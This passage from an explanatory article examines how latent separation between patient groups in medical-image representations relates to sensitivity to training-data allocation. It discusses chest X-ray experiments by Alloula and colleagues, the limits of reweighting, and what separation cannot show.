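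These correlations are based on few attributes, with only five for the skin images. Several of the X-ray attributes probably overlap. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients too ill to stand, so scanner type, body position and the presence of medical devices may largely reflect the same difference between patients.

A correlation also can't show that separation causes the sensitivity, so Alloula and colleagues tried to reduce the separation. When training on the chest X-rays, they added a penalty that pulled the groups' average representations together for each label. Across five attributes with high separation, average separation fell by about 13%, from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope of accuracy against allocation fell from 0.010 to 0.000.

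This is the best evidence that separation plays a causal role, but there is another possible explanation. The penalty lowered overall accuracy from 0.794 to 0.737, so it evidently removed information about the disease. A last layer with less useful information may respond less to any change in its training data. Comparing this penalty's effect with that of one that lowers accuracy by the same amount without targeting the groups would help distinguish the two explanations. At a separation of 0.87, the theorem sets no limit on how much a group's accuracy can change, so it can't explain the result.

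In the most practical test, Alloula and colleagues produced representations of MIMIC X-rays with CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large models trained on over a million radiology images. They then trained a single classification layer on 16,000 of these representations at different allocations. In both models, imaging attributes such as view and scanner type had the highest separation, followed by age, sex and race. Correlations between separation and sensitivity to allocation ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

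With CheXagent, using equal numbers of each view or scanner type raised average group accuracy compared with using only one type. The gain was about 3 points according to the paper's text and over 2 according to its chart caption. Balancing by sex or race made hardly any difference. A developer choosing between more side views and more X-rays of women would therefore do better to collect the side views, at least for this task. But the MIMIC X-rays are already 65% frontal and 35% side views, so balancing them exactly would probably help less than adding a view that was missing entirely.

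### Why the ideal predictor gives a different answer

These results seem to contradict the reweighting formula, in which group weights don't change the ideal predictor if the group can be determined from the input. Allocation had the largest effects where latent separation was high, which means that the representation contained a good deal of information about the group.

The difference arises because a real model, unlike the ideal predictor, has to learn each group's input-to-label mapping from a limited number of examples. If the mappings have little in common, most of the examples useful for a group come from that group, and the group's allocation determines how many of them the model gets.

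Suppose that each group needs its own mapping and that a model's error exceeds the ideal predictor's by 2/√n_g:

| Total training examples | Excess error at 10% allocation | Excess error at 50% allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

Balancing reduces the group's error by 11 points with the smaller dataset but by only 0.3 points with the larger one. With unlimited data, the benefit disappears, as the reweighting formula predicts. In their experiments, Alloula and colleagues likewise found that allocation mattered slightly more with a smaller fine-tuning set.

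Another reason is that a linear last layer may not be flexible enough to represent a separate mapping for each group, even if R reveals the group. The layer then fits a compromise between the groups, which depends on their shares of the training data no matter how much data there is. The reweighting formula also doesn't cover an allocation of 0%, because it requires some examples from every group.

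When separation is low, allocation also has little effect, because the same features indicate the label in both groups and examples from one group are useful for the other. The ideal predictor can still change if the groups have different label rates, as in the example with cut-offs, but balanced accuracy stays about the same.

High separation is therefore a much stronger reason to collect more examples from a group than to give its existing examples more weight. Reweighting doesn't add the missing information, though it can change how a limited model trades off performance between groups.

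### What latent separation leaves open

A strong dependence on allocation doesn't show which allocation is best. If accuracy in each of two groups rises linearly with that group's share of the training data, and the slopes are equal, then changing the allocation raises one group's accuracy by as much as it lowers the other's, and the average over the two groups stays the same. Balancing the dataset can raise that average only if the first examples from a group help more than later ones, and a straight line can't represent that difference. Alloula and colleagues warn against precise recommendations, such as a mix of 40% women and 60% men, because noise and differences between examples would make them unreliable.

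Separation doesn't identify the causal graph either. In the earlier example of two explanations for the same records, a sign of disease appeared in 10% of the people labelled healthy in group 0 and 17.8% in group 1. If the representation captures only this sign, the distance between the two groups' "healthy" people is 0.078 whether group 1's records miss half its cases or its healthy members show the sign more often. A training experiment wouldn't show which explanation is right if its test labels came from the same records, because a model that missed the same diagnoses would appear accurate.

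The allocation experiments also kept the label rate within each group, P(Y | A), unchanged, as group balancing does. Joint balancing changes these rates. A flat allocation curve for sex therefore shows that collecting more X-rays of women is unlikely to help, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from jointly balancing sex and disease.
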